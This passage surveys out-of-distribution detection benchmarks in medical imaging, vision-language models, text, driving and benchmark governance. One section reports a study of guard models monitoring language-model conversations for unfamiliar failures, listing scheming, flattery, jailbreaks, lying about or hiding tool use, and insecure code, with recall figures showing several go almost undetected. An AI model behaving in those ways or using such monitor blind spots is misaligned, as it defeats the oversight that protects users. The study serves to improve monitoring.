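Residual is the part of ViM that uses only features, and SCALE is a successor to ASH. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.40 for the 23 detectors other than MDSEns, which needs separate treatment. SCALE ranks first on ImageNet-1K but ninth of the 23 on the medical average, so choosing it for these tasks would have been about as good as choosing a detector at random.

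Detector rankings don't match closely across the medical benchmarks either. The rank correlation, calculated in the same way, is 0.61 between MIDOG and OASIS-3, 0.26 between PhaKIR and OASIS-3, and 0.16 between MIDOG and PhaKIR. ViM, Residual and Mahalanobis are among the top four of the 23 detectors on all three benchmarks, but the order of the others changes a lot. Some of that variation is probably noise, because each benchmark uses one trained network and between 181 and 427 ID test images, and on MIDOG a dozen detectors score between 54% and 59%.

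Scores based on the classifier's output fail partly because the classifier is more confident about unknown objects than known ones. On PhaKIR, the average top probability for images labelled "grasper" is 79% for ID images and 94% for the robotic instruments. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may make the features of each class more compact and help feature-based detectors. The small training sets don't obviously explain the partial reversal, since Tajwar and colleagues found that Mahalanobis got worse relative to MSP when they reduced the training data.

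### The winner that learned the scanners

MDSEns, the multi-layer version of Mahalanobis, has the highest medical average, 96.1%. Its layer weights come from a regression on ID and OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues fitted this regression on validation images from the same near-OOD datasets they used for testing, a practice that Lee and Kang found to inflate scores.

They also warn that the result may be misleading because MDSEns mainly responds to covariate shift. In five of MIDOG's seven near-OOD groups, the scanner or stain changes along with the type of cancer, and MDSEns has an AUROC of about 99% or more on each. The other two groups come from the same institute, with the same scanner and stain as the ID images, and MDSEns has an AUROC of only 71.5% and 73.8% on them.

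The fitted weights also depend on the OOD data. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found that the regression gave more weight to early layers on MIDOG, middle layers on PhaKIR and late layers on ImageNet-1K. The weights differed even between SSB-hard and NINCO. Their proposed detector, PRISM, joins the features of all the chosen layers into one vector and fits its statistics to ID data alone. With one default configuration, it had the best mean AUROC and the best average rank across natural, medical and industrial images. So a detector can transfer better than the usual rankings suggest, though a domain that its designers hadn't tried would be a stronger test of a default configuration.

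The FPR@95 figures in *OpenMIBOOD* must be the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD images, although the text describes a threshold at which it classifies 95% of ID data correctly. The values for the individual MIDOG datasets are multiples of 1/251, and there are 251 ID test images. When MDSEns catches 95% of OOD images, it wrongly flags 12% of ID images on the medical near-OOD data and 89% on ImageNet-1K.

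### Why rankings change with vision-language models

Rankings are just as unstable for detectors that use CLIP and similar models without further training. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors with 17 ID datasets, and each detector had an FPR@95 of at least 89% on at least one of them. Among the five detectors that use no extra vocabulary, changing only the vision-language model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

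They explain many of the reversals by two properties of the similarities between an image and the class names. Level is the highest similarity, and sharpness is how far it is above the average. Suppose one photograph has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three names, and another has 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. MCM gives both the same score because softmax depends only on differences, while MaxLogit scores the first as more likely to be ID. With bird species as ID data, level separates ID from OOD images well, and FPR@95 is 2% for MaxLogit compared with 23% for MCM. On ImageNet-1K, sharpness is more informative, and MCM does better.

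Adding NegLabel's extra vocabulary to MCM lowers its FPR@95 by 13 points on ImageNet but raises it by 38 points on handwritten digits. NegLabel picks nearly the same words for both datasets, but words that contrast with ImageNet's classes may not contrast with digits. De la Jara and colleagues recommend that papers report the worst result over several ID datasets and that users retest a detector whenever the ID data or the model changes.

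### What a brightness histogram can detect

Medical segmentation models mark the part of a scan that shows, for example, a tumour. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, built 13 test setups for such models. Six use chest CT scans with lung nodules as ID data, and seven use brain MRI scans with a tumour of the nerve for hearing and balance. The OOD scans come from other scanners, patients or body parts, or contain artificial faults.

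Besides six existing methods, they tested a very simple one that ignores the segmentation model:

1. Rescale each scan and count the share of its points at each level of brightness.
2. Compress this histogram into fewer numbers.
3. Measure the distance to the nearest training scan's histogram.

The histogram method had an average FPR@95 of 25% and reached 0% in six of the 13 setups. The best existing method, which compares features from inside the segmentation network, averaged 31%. An early version of the histogram method came second in the 2022 Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge. On the MRI setups, even a score based only on the volume of tissue the model marks had a lower average FPR@95 (60%) than three uncertainty methods (80% to 83%).

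The next table shows FPR@95 alongside the Dice score, which measures how well the segmentation matches the correct one. A perfect match scores 1.

| OOD scans | Histogram | Network features | Softmax entropy | Dice, ID → OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, other scanners | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0.92 → 0.89 |
| MRI, artificial noise | 47% | 33% | 75% | 0.92 → 0.57 |
| CT, abdomen | 51% | 13% | 78% | 0.50 → 0.03 |
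| CT, other scanners | 88% | 89% | 83% | 0.50 → 0.18 |

The histogram rejects nearly every MRI scan from other scanners, although the model segments those scans almost as well as ID scans. It accepts 88% of CT scans from other scanners, which the model segments much worse. A perfect detection score can therefore result from a difference in brightness alone, and it doesn't show that a detector finds the scans on which the model fails.

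Every benchmark should include a trivial baseline, such as a histogram. Without the histogram for comparison, a neural detector with an FPR@95 of 0% on the MRI scanner setup would look impressive. OpenMIBOOD has no such baseline among its 24 detectors, so readers can't tell how close a histogram would come to MDSEns's score.

The baseline should fit the data. Brightness works for images and predicted volume for segmentation, and length is an obvious choice for text. Designers can keep a setup that the baseline solves, because a hospital may still want to know when images come from a new scanner. But papers should report such setups separately from those the baseline can't solve.

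### Unfamiliar failures of language models

Companies monitor conversations with language models using guard models, which are classifiers trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. A guard model may miss a kind of failure that was absent from its training data, but existing guard models were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a kind of failure that the data doesn't include.

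In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) solve this by training their own guard models on restricted data. Their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), has about 85,000 labelled training conversations and seven test sets, each with a kind of failure that they kept out of the training data. To check for leaks, they had a language model search samples of the training and test data for each kind of failure. It usually flagged less than 1% of the training sample, mostly by mistake. They also checked that surface measures such as length don't easily distinguish the test sets from the training data. The base models' pretraining data may include similar failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that models mostly learn what counts as unsafe in later training.

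The main metric is recall, the share of unsafe conversations that a monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar safe ones. The table gives results for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, alone and combined with two OOD detectors, Mahalanobis distance and perplexity. Perplexity is high when a language model predicts a text badly.

| Failure in the test set | Guard model | With both OOD detectors |
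|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rises from 38.8% to 45.7%, but these averages include an eighth set, of unsafe conversations like those in the training data. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, average recall is lower but rises slightly more, from 31.3% to 39.2%. Three of the seven failures remain almost undetected.

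The researchers chose the OOD score's weight without using any OOD data. They took the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. Designers of image benchmarks could copy this rule for detectors that combine several scores.

MOOD also tests for false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text, using 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flags none of them. Adding perplexity raises the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance instead raises it to 98.4%. If 1% of a service's safe conversations were in Swahili, the combination with Mahalanobis distance would flag about 2% of all safe conversations instead of the intended 1%, and about half of those false alarms would be on Swahili conversations.

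After the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis monitor's training data, it flagged only 7.6%, and recall didn't fall. This shows that developers can fix a false alarm once they know about it, but not how the monitor would handle another kind of harmless text that nobody anticipated.

### Text classification and driving

Some tests of text classifiers pair one ID dataset with unrelated OOD datasets, as early image benchmarks did. For example, Balachandran used sentences from film reviews as ID data and newsgroup posts, news articles and sentence pairs as OOD data. His leak test did not flag any of these dataset pairs.

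CLINC150, which Stefan Larson and colleagues released in 2019, is closer to a real application. It contains requests to a digital assistant, such as asking for a bank balance, in 150 categories, plus 1,200 requests that fit none of them. Like the image benchmarks, it doesn't allow ID and OOD labels to overlap. Its main measures are accuracy on the known categories and the share of unknown requests that the system catches. But its OOD training, validation and test requests come from the same collection, so a detector fitted on the training requests would also need testing on requests from another source.

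Driving requires larger changes, because a street scene can contain many known objects and one unknown object. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark that Robin Chan and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore scores detectors pixel by pixel. One of its two tracks keeps the new-class definition, so detectors must find objects outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes. In the other track, they must find any obstacle on the road, including objects of known classes, because a car has to avoid those too.

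Pixel scores give a large nearby object far more weight than a small distant one, so SegmentMeIfYouCan also measures how well a detector finds each object. Its organisers keep the test labels private, which makes tuning on the test data harder.

### Which rules are general?

In all these fields, the data used to fit a detector shouldn't contain the unknown classes or failures used to test it, and some test data should come from sources that weren't used to fit it. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which is about recognizing images that aren't photographs of the retina, for example, reserves an external set of images for testing. Papers should also state which data they used for tuning and report a trivial baseline.

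Other choices depend on the use:

| Benchmark | What the detector should flag | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD | New classes | AUROC |
| OpenMIBOOD | New classes and, in a separate test, covariate shift | AUROC |
| MOOD | Unsafe conversations, but not harmless unfamiliar ones | Recall at 1% false alarms |
| CLINC150 | Requests outside the known categories | Recall and accuracy on known categories |
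| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Unknown objects or, in one track, any obstacle | AUPR over pixels and scores per object |

The consequences of errors differ just as much. A false alarm may make a pathologist take an extra look, block an answer or make a car brake suddenly on a motorway, so no single threshold or set of weights suits all three uses.

One objection is that a separate benchmark for every field would bring back the fragmentation OpenOOD was meant to end. Researchers could again choose the benchmark on which their method wins, and readers would have trouble comparing papers. This is a real danger, because even OpenMIBOOD, which uses OpenOOD's code, differs from OpenOOD in how it treats covariate shift and where its tuning data come from.

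But a single image benchmark would hide the differences between uses, and the medical results show that its ranking of detectors can be badly misleading. Fields can use their own data and still share the three general rules, the software and a few detectors such as MSP and Mahalanobis.

Designers can also check whether a new benchmark adds anything by running existing detectors on it. If the detectors rank almost the same as on an older benchmark, as with ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, the new one adds little information about rankings. The medical benchmarks do add information, because the ranking changes a lot on them.

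## How could researchers converge on a shared protocol?

Researchers could most easily converge on a small, versioned core benchmark that comes with results for older detectors and lets them add tests for their own applications. Choosing a benchmark is a coordination problem, because a result is more useful to its author if other papers use the same data. But agreement isn't enough, because researchers can also agree on faulty data.

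A better benchmark may fail to spread if few detectors have published results on it. Suppose an author choosing a suite values each older detector with published results at 1 point, because it saves a rerun, and cleaner data at 5 points. An old suite with results for 20 detectors is worth 20 points, and a new, cleaner suite with results for three is worth 8, so the author stays with the old one. The new suite would be worth 25 points if it had all 20 results. No single author has a reason to produce the missing results, but the new suite's designers do. OpenOOD's developers ran about 40 methods themselves, which probably helped it spread.

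### What keeps researchers apart

The example assumes that authors want fair comparisons, but they also want their method to win. Suppose a new detector is exactly as good as its rival and has an independent 50% chance of winning on each dataset. If the benchmark fixes four datasets in advance, the new detector has a 6% chance of winning on all four. If its authors can test on ten datasets and report only four, they have an 83% chance of being able to report four wins.

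The choice of real tasks also changes which model ranks first. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, ranked more than 55 language models on subsets of SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once. They also ranked 32 image models on a suite of 19 tasks. The correlation between the ranking on a single task and the ranking on the whole suite averaged about 0.60, and for some tasks it was negative.

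Researchers can use the same data and still follow different protocols. Hundreds of papers have tested game-playing agents on the same collection of Atari games, but Dehghani and colleagues found that some used 49 games and others 57. Some papers chose settings on the whole collection, while others tuned them separately for each game.

#### Rerunning and copying

The compute needed to rerun an older method depends on its type. A post-hoc detector needs one pass over OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test images, about 110,000 not counting Textures and OpenImage-O. Training a ResNet-50 usually takes about 90 passes over 1.28 million images, so checking a method that changes the training means processing roughly a thousand times as many images.

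Missing code adds to the work. *Position* (2026) looked at papers accepted by five major machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share with public code had been rising for years, but in 2025 it fell at every conference. Coding agents can rewrite missing code, so they could take over some of this work, but someone still has to pay for the computing. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* gives agents instructions for joining a community effort to reproduce the main claims of every paper at one of these conferences.

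Researchers can copy results from an earlier paper's table instead of rerunning the experiments, but only if they use the same datasets. This can keep a dataset in use after its faults are known. For instance, an author who dropped SSB-hard because of its contamination would lose half of OpenOOD's near-OOD comparison for ImageNet-1K. Reviewers add to the pressure because they often ask for results on a well-known dataset, whether or not it suits the method.

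The same thing is happening in graph learning, which deals with data such as linked web pages. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collected results from published papers and found that old datasets with known problems were becoming more popular. Papers also often reported results for older methods that were weaker than the best known results for those methods. The best known result for a simple type of neural network beat every more complex method in 57.3% of the papers that used a dataset called Cornell.

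#### Concentration without agreement

Machine-learning researchers do tend to settle on a few datasets, even when nobody organises it. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this for 133 tasks, such as image generation and face recognition. They used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. If xᵢ is the number of times papers on a task use dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

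G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

They multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Four datasets with 10, 10, 10 and 70 uses would give 0.60, the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of the tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015.

A high Gini coefficient doesn't mean that papers are comparable. Every OOD detection paper could test on SVHN and Textures but use different ID data, tuning rules and averaging methods.

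The popular datasets were also often made for other tasks. In half of the computer-vision tasks, such borrowed datasets accounted for at least 72% of dataset use. OOD detection is an extreme case, since most of its test images come from datasets built for other purposes. Places, for example, was built for scene recognition, so its creators had no reason to exclude images containing ImageNet objects.

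Open-set recognition and OOD detection also keep separate conventions, although they address nearly the same problem. A method tested on class splits of one dataset therefore has few comparable results on pairs of different datasets. Zhang and colleagues list confusing terminology, inconsistent datasets and erroneous practices as three pitfalls that have held back evaluation.

#### Withdrawn data and tired maintainers

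Datasets can also become unavailable. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) notes that Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, is no longer public because it contained offensive images and used derogatory terms as categories. The CIFAR datasets are still available, but the original Outlier Exposure experiments used Tiny Images as training outliers, so researchers who respect its withdrawal can no longer repeat them exactly.

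Face recognition had a similar problem. Koch and colleagues list the eight most used datasets in that field, and two of them, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, had been retracted. MS-Celeb-1M was retracted because of serious ethical violations. The paper's usage counts include papers from before the retractions, so they don't show how many researchers kept using the data afterwards.

Shared websites need maintenance too. Papers with Code, which started in 2018, linked papers to code and collected their results in public leaderboards. Facebook later took it over, and it closed in July 2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) lists old benchmark tables and task leaderboards among the losses and says the information is not fully recoverable. Coursera says the data are still public, but even a complete copy wouldn't replace a working site that accepts new results.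 In a discussion titled *Reviving Papers with Code*, the manager who had acquired the site for Facebook welcomed its move to Hugging Face and wrote that Facebook had let it "rot". The study by Koch and colleagues relied on the site's data, so the site's closure also made it harder to measure whether fields are converging.

OpenOOD hasn't closed, but it depends on a small group that, as of June 2026, had not released a new version for three years.

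Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, blame such problems on how little researchers value infrastructure work. They surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, an outside tool that scores how toxic a text is. Its owner had retrained the model without telling users, which changed research results. They conclude that a field should build and govern its own measurement tools.

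### Precedents from neighbouring fields

Researchers in related areas have tried at least four ways to standardize how methods are tested. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared code library for training models that work in new settings. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a curated leaderboard for adversarial robustness, the ability to resist tiny image changes designed to fool a classifier. The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, which David Zimmerer and colleagues started in 2020, is a competition with hidden test data. Many conferences also have reviewing rules or checklists.

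| Mechanism | Who decides | Who pays | How errors are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Its developers | Facebook AI Research, where they worked | Anyone can propose a change to the code |
| RobustBench | Its maintainers, under published entry rules | Universities, largely through public grants | Maintainers rerun entries; outsiders can submit stronger tests |
| Medical challenge | Its organisers | Organisers pay for testing, participants for training | Organisers have to find faults in the hidden data themselves |
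| Reviewing rules | Conferences | Authors and reviewers, through extra work | Reviewers can object before publication |

#### DomainBed

DomainBed's first version compared nine algorithms on seven datasets. Every algorithm got the same tuning budget of 20 random settings for each test, and the developers repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. One of the nine was ordinary training on all the available data, and none of the others beat its average accuracy by more than one point.

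Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four common datasets. On PACS, which includes photographs, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this doesn't refute the earlier work, because they used a larger network and better data augmentation, which might have helped the other methods too. But it shows that researchers can report progress for years against baselines that are too weak.

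Others soon adopted the library. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) used it to compare a new method with 18 others. It also reported that DomainBed's code and random seeds produced different settings from the ones originally tested, and so did not reproduce the published results. A shared library therefore needs an archive of the exact settings used for each table of results.

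#### RobustBench

Papers on adversarial robustness often overstated their results because researchers had tested their models with weak attacks. RobustBench's maintainers run the same set of strong attacks on each model themselves. One paper had reported that its classifier correctly classified 52.4% of images under attack. RobustBench's attacks reduced this to 18.5%, and a further attack designed for that model reduced it to 7.4%.

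The maintainers added a check for this failure. One of the standard attacks needs no access to the network's internals, so it should rarely succeed where the others fail. If it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the others, the software displays a warning that the result may be unreliable. The leaderboard also has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so an outsider's correction appears beside the standard result.

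New entries need a public paper and a copy of the trained model. Authors can temporarily list a result without the model, but the maintainers mark it as unverified and may remove it later. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to test the claims, but they did so too rarely, and the site did not keep up with new research.

RobustBench has stayed in use, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. It is also the best example for OOD detection to follow, because rerunning a post-hoc detector takes so little compute. OpenOOD already has the software and the trained networks, so its maintainers could require working code for each new post-hoc entry and run it themselves. For methods that need new training, they could ask for the trained networks, as RobustBench does.

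#### Hidden data and reviewing rules

In the medical challenge, participants train on scans without known abnormalities and submit software that the organisers run on the hidden scans. Participants can't tune a detector directly on the hidden scans, although they can still learn something about them from repeated submissions. The hidden test also gave simple methods a fair chance. For example, the brightness histogram came second in 2022.

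Hiding the data has a serious drawback for OOD detection, because outsiders can't check the labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues found in-distribution objects in the common OOD test sets for ImageNet only because they could look at the images. Competitions also have deadlines, and Croce and colleagues note that two earlier robustness competitions could capture only the best defences that existed at the time.

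Reviewing rules reach more authors than any one library, but there is less evidence that they change what researchers do. Dehghani and colleagues propose a checklist for reviewers and mention that language-processing conferences have told reviewers not to reject a paper merely because it doesn't beat the best existing result. Such a rule could make selective reporting less tempting. But the fall in code sharing in 2025 suggests that good habits may not last unless conferences enforce them.

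None of this was a controlled comparison. Adversarial robustness may have suited a leaderboard unusually well, because researchers can use a stronger attack to prove that a model's claimed robustness was too high. They can't refute an OOD detector's score in the same way, since a new OOD dataset on which the detector fails may be a different task.

### Should there be one standard?

The main argument for a single standard is that it prevents researchers from choosing data that favours their methods. It also saves work, because a large institution can pay for a dataset once and everyone else can use it. Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, has no such standard, for example. Dehghani and colleagues describe papers in this field that use the same public data but different test splits and metrics. In one case, methods swapped ranks when the metric changed.

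One argument against a standard is that researchers may overfit to a fixed test. If they see how every earlier method scored before they design the next one, the test data gradually influence the designs. In theory, someone who deliberately exploits this can inflate the accuracy on N test images by on the order of √(i/N) after i attempts, so small, carefully checked sets are the most vulnerable to this. With 60 attempts, the inflation would be about 10 percentage points for a set the size of NINCO and 30 for one the size of Fi-ImageNet-1k, apart from a constant factor.

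In practice, the effect seems to be much smaller in image classification. Classifiers ranked much the same on ImageNet-V2 as on the original test images. A study of Kaggle competitions also found no significant overfitting in classification.

These findings are less reassuring for OOD detection because they cover new images of the same classes, whereas a detector in use meets new kinds of OOD data. A method can avoid overfitting to the images in SSB-hard and NINCO and still suit those two datasets unusually well. ASH and ReAct ranked low on Fi-ImageNet-1k, which is consistent with this, though the backbones also differed.

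A standard can also draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. *VanillaBench* criticises RobustBench for listing only robust models, which hides how much ordinary accuracy those models give up. RobustBench also excludes some defences, such as classifiers that behave randomly, because its standard attacks can't test them reliably. Croce and colleagues admit that this may bias the leaderboard. Similarly, an OOD benchmark that tested only for new classes would give researchers little reason to work on detecting black frames from a broken camera.

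The third problem is that a standard makes errors harder to remove. Dehghani and colleagues cite an audit that found wrong labels on 6% of ImageNet's validation images, and correcting such errors changed the ranking of models with similar scores. The more papers use a dataset, the more comparisons researchers lose by replacing it.

These objections are much stronger against a standard that is permanent or claims to cover everything than against a limited one that its maintainers revise on a schedule. Without any standard, authors can choose the data themselves, which seems worse than using a standard with a known bias.

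### A small core with additions

A core protocol for ImageNet-1K classifiers could use NINCO as the harder set and OpenImage-O as the easier one, because both have few wrong labels. It would fix the exact images, the tuning data, the metrics and at least two backbones. These would include a ResNet and a vision transformer, since detector rankings differ between them. The release should include results for MSP, Mahalanobis and other common detectors.

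Each application would then add its own tests. A hospital might add scans from other machines, and a factory might add photographs from a dirty camera. Papers would report these results alongside the core results, without averaging the two, and state whether the detector should accept or reject the added images. A paper on brain scans couldn't use the ImageNet images, but it could still use the same code, tuning rules and standard detectors.

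Authors could still choose favourable additions, but readers would at least have one set of results that the authors didn't choose. Reviewers could simply ask for results on the core, and the pressure that now keeps old datasets in use would help keep the core in use.

Version numbers would let the core change without confusing anyone. The long-running evaluation programmes WMT, for translation, and TREC, for text search, regularly change their test data, and Dehghani and colleagues recommend such "living" benchmarks. Each version of an OOD core could add one hidden test set, whose images would be published when the next version comes out. Keeping the set hidden would limit tuning on it, and publishing it later would let outsiders check the labels. The version number also has to cover the code and the trained networks, because an unannounced change to either can alter the results, as happened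 with Perspective.

### How to retire a faulty dataset

When maintainers replace a dataset, older papers have results only on the old one. Researchers can't convert those results with a formula because the effect of cleaning differs too much between detectors. Cleaning the Places sample, for example, lowered the FPR@95 of MSP by about 20 points and that of Mahalanobis by about 26.

Maintainers can avoid this problem by saving each detector's score for every image. If they later remove some images, they can recalculate AUROC and FPR@95 without rerunning the detectors. For 60 detectors and the 49,000 images in SSB-hard, that is about three million numbers, which fit in a small file. Replacing images with new ones requires rerunning the detectors, so maintainers should archive the code and networks too.

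A retirement could then go as follows:

1. The maintainers publish the evidence of the fault and mark the dataset as due for retirement.
2. They release a cleaned or replacement dataset under a new version number, with results for all archived detectors.
3. For about a year, papers report both versions.
4. The old dataset leaves the ranking, but its results stay online with a note on what was wrong.

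Most of the effort on SSB-hard would go into cleaning it. Checking the 48,600 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues didn't inspect would take one person 135 hours at ten seconds each, and one round might not be enough. Replacing the dataset with a smaller one might take less work.

*Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of language models for Iraqi Arabic, usefully distinguishes retracting results from superseding them. Its maintainers publicly retracted two results after the scores suggested a technical failure, kept the records and retested both models. When they later improved the testing software, they reran every model, and the new results superseded the old ones without erasing them. An OOD leaderboard could retract a score if a detector had been tuned on the test data, and mark it as superseded if only the dataset had changed.

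Withdrawing a dataset for ethical reasons requires a different procedure, because the maintainers can't keep distributing the images during a transition year. Saved scores would preserve the comparisons between detectors already tested on the data, but nobody could add a new detector.

### Who would run it?

The people with the most expertise to decide when a dataset is bad enough to retire often have their own detectors in the ranking. Yixuan Li, for example, co-wrote both the MOS and OpenOOD v1.5 papers. There is no sign that this biased the benchmark, which ranks MOS below MSP on the near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. But published rules and a few decision-makers from other groups, such as the PyTorch-OOD developers, would make disputes easier to settle. The PyTorch-OOD and OpenOOD developers also disagree about covariate shift, so a core protocol that both groups accepted would be more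 likely to spread.

Funding is harder to arrange. Koch and colleagues found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of dataset use in their data. They welcome conference tracks that reward work on datasets, but think researchers at poorer institutions will also need substantial funding to create good ones. Maintenance needs funding too, since researchers usually earn grants and publications for the first release, not for later corrections.

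A core of two datasets would at least be easy to maintain. Its maintainers could store the image lists, scores, code and networks in a public archive as well as on the project's own site. If they lost interest or their employer closed the project, another group could continue from the last version.
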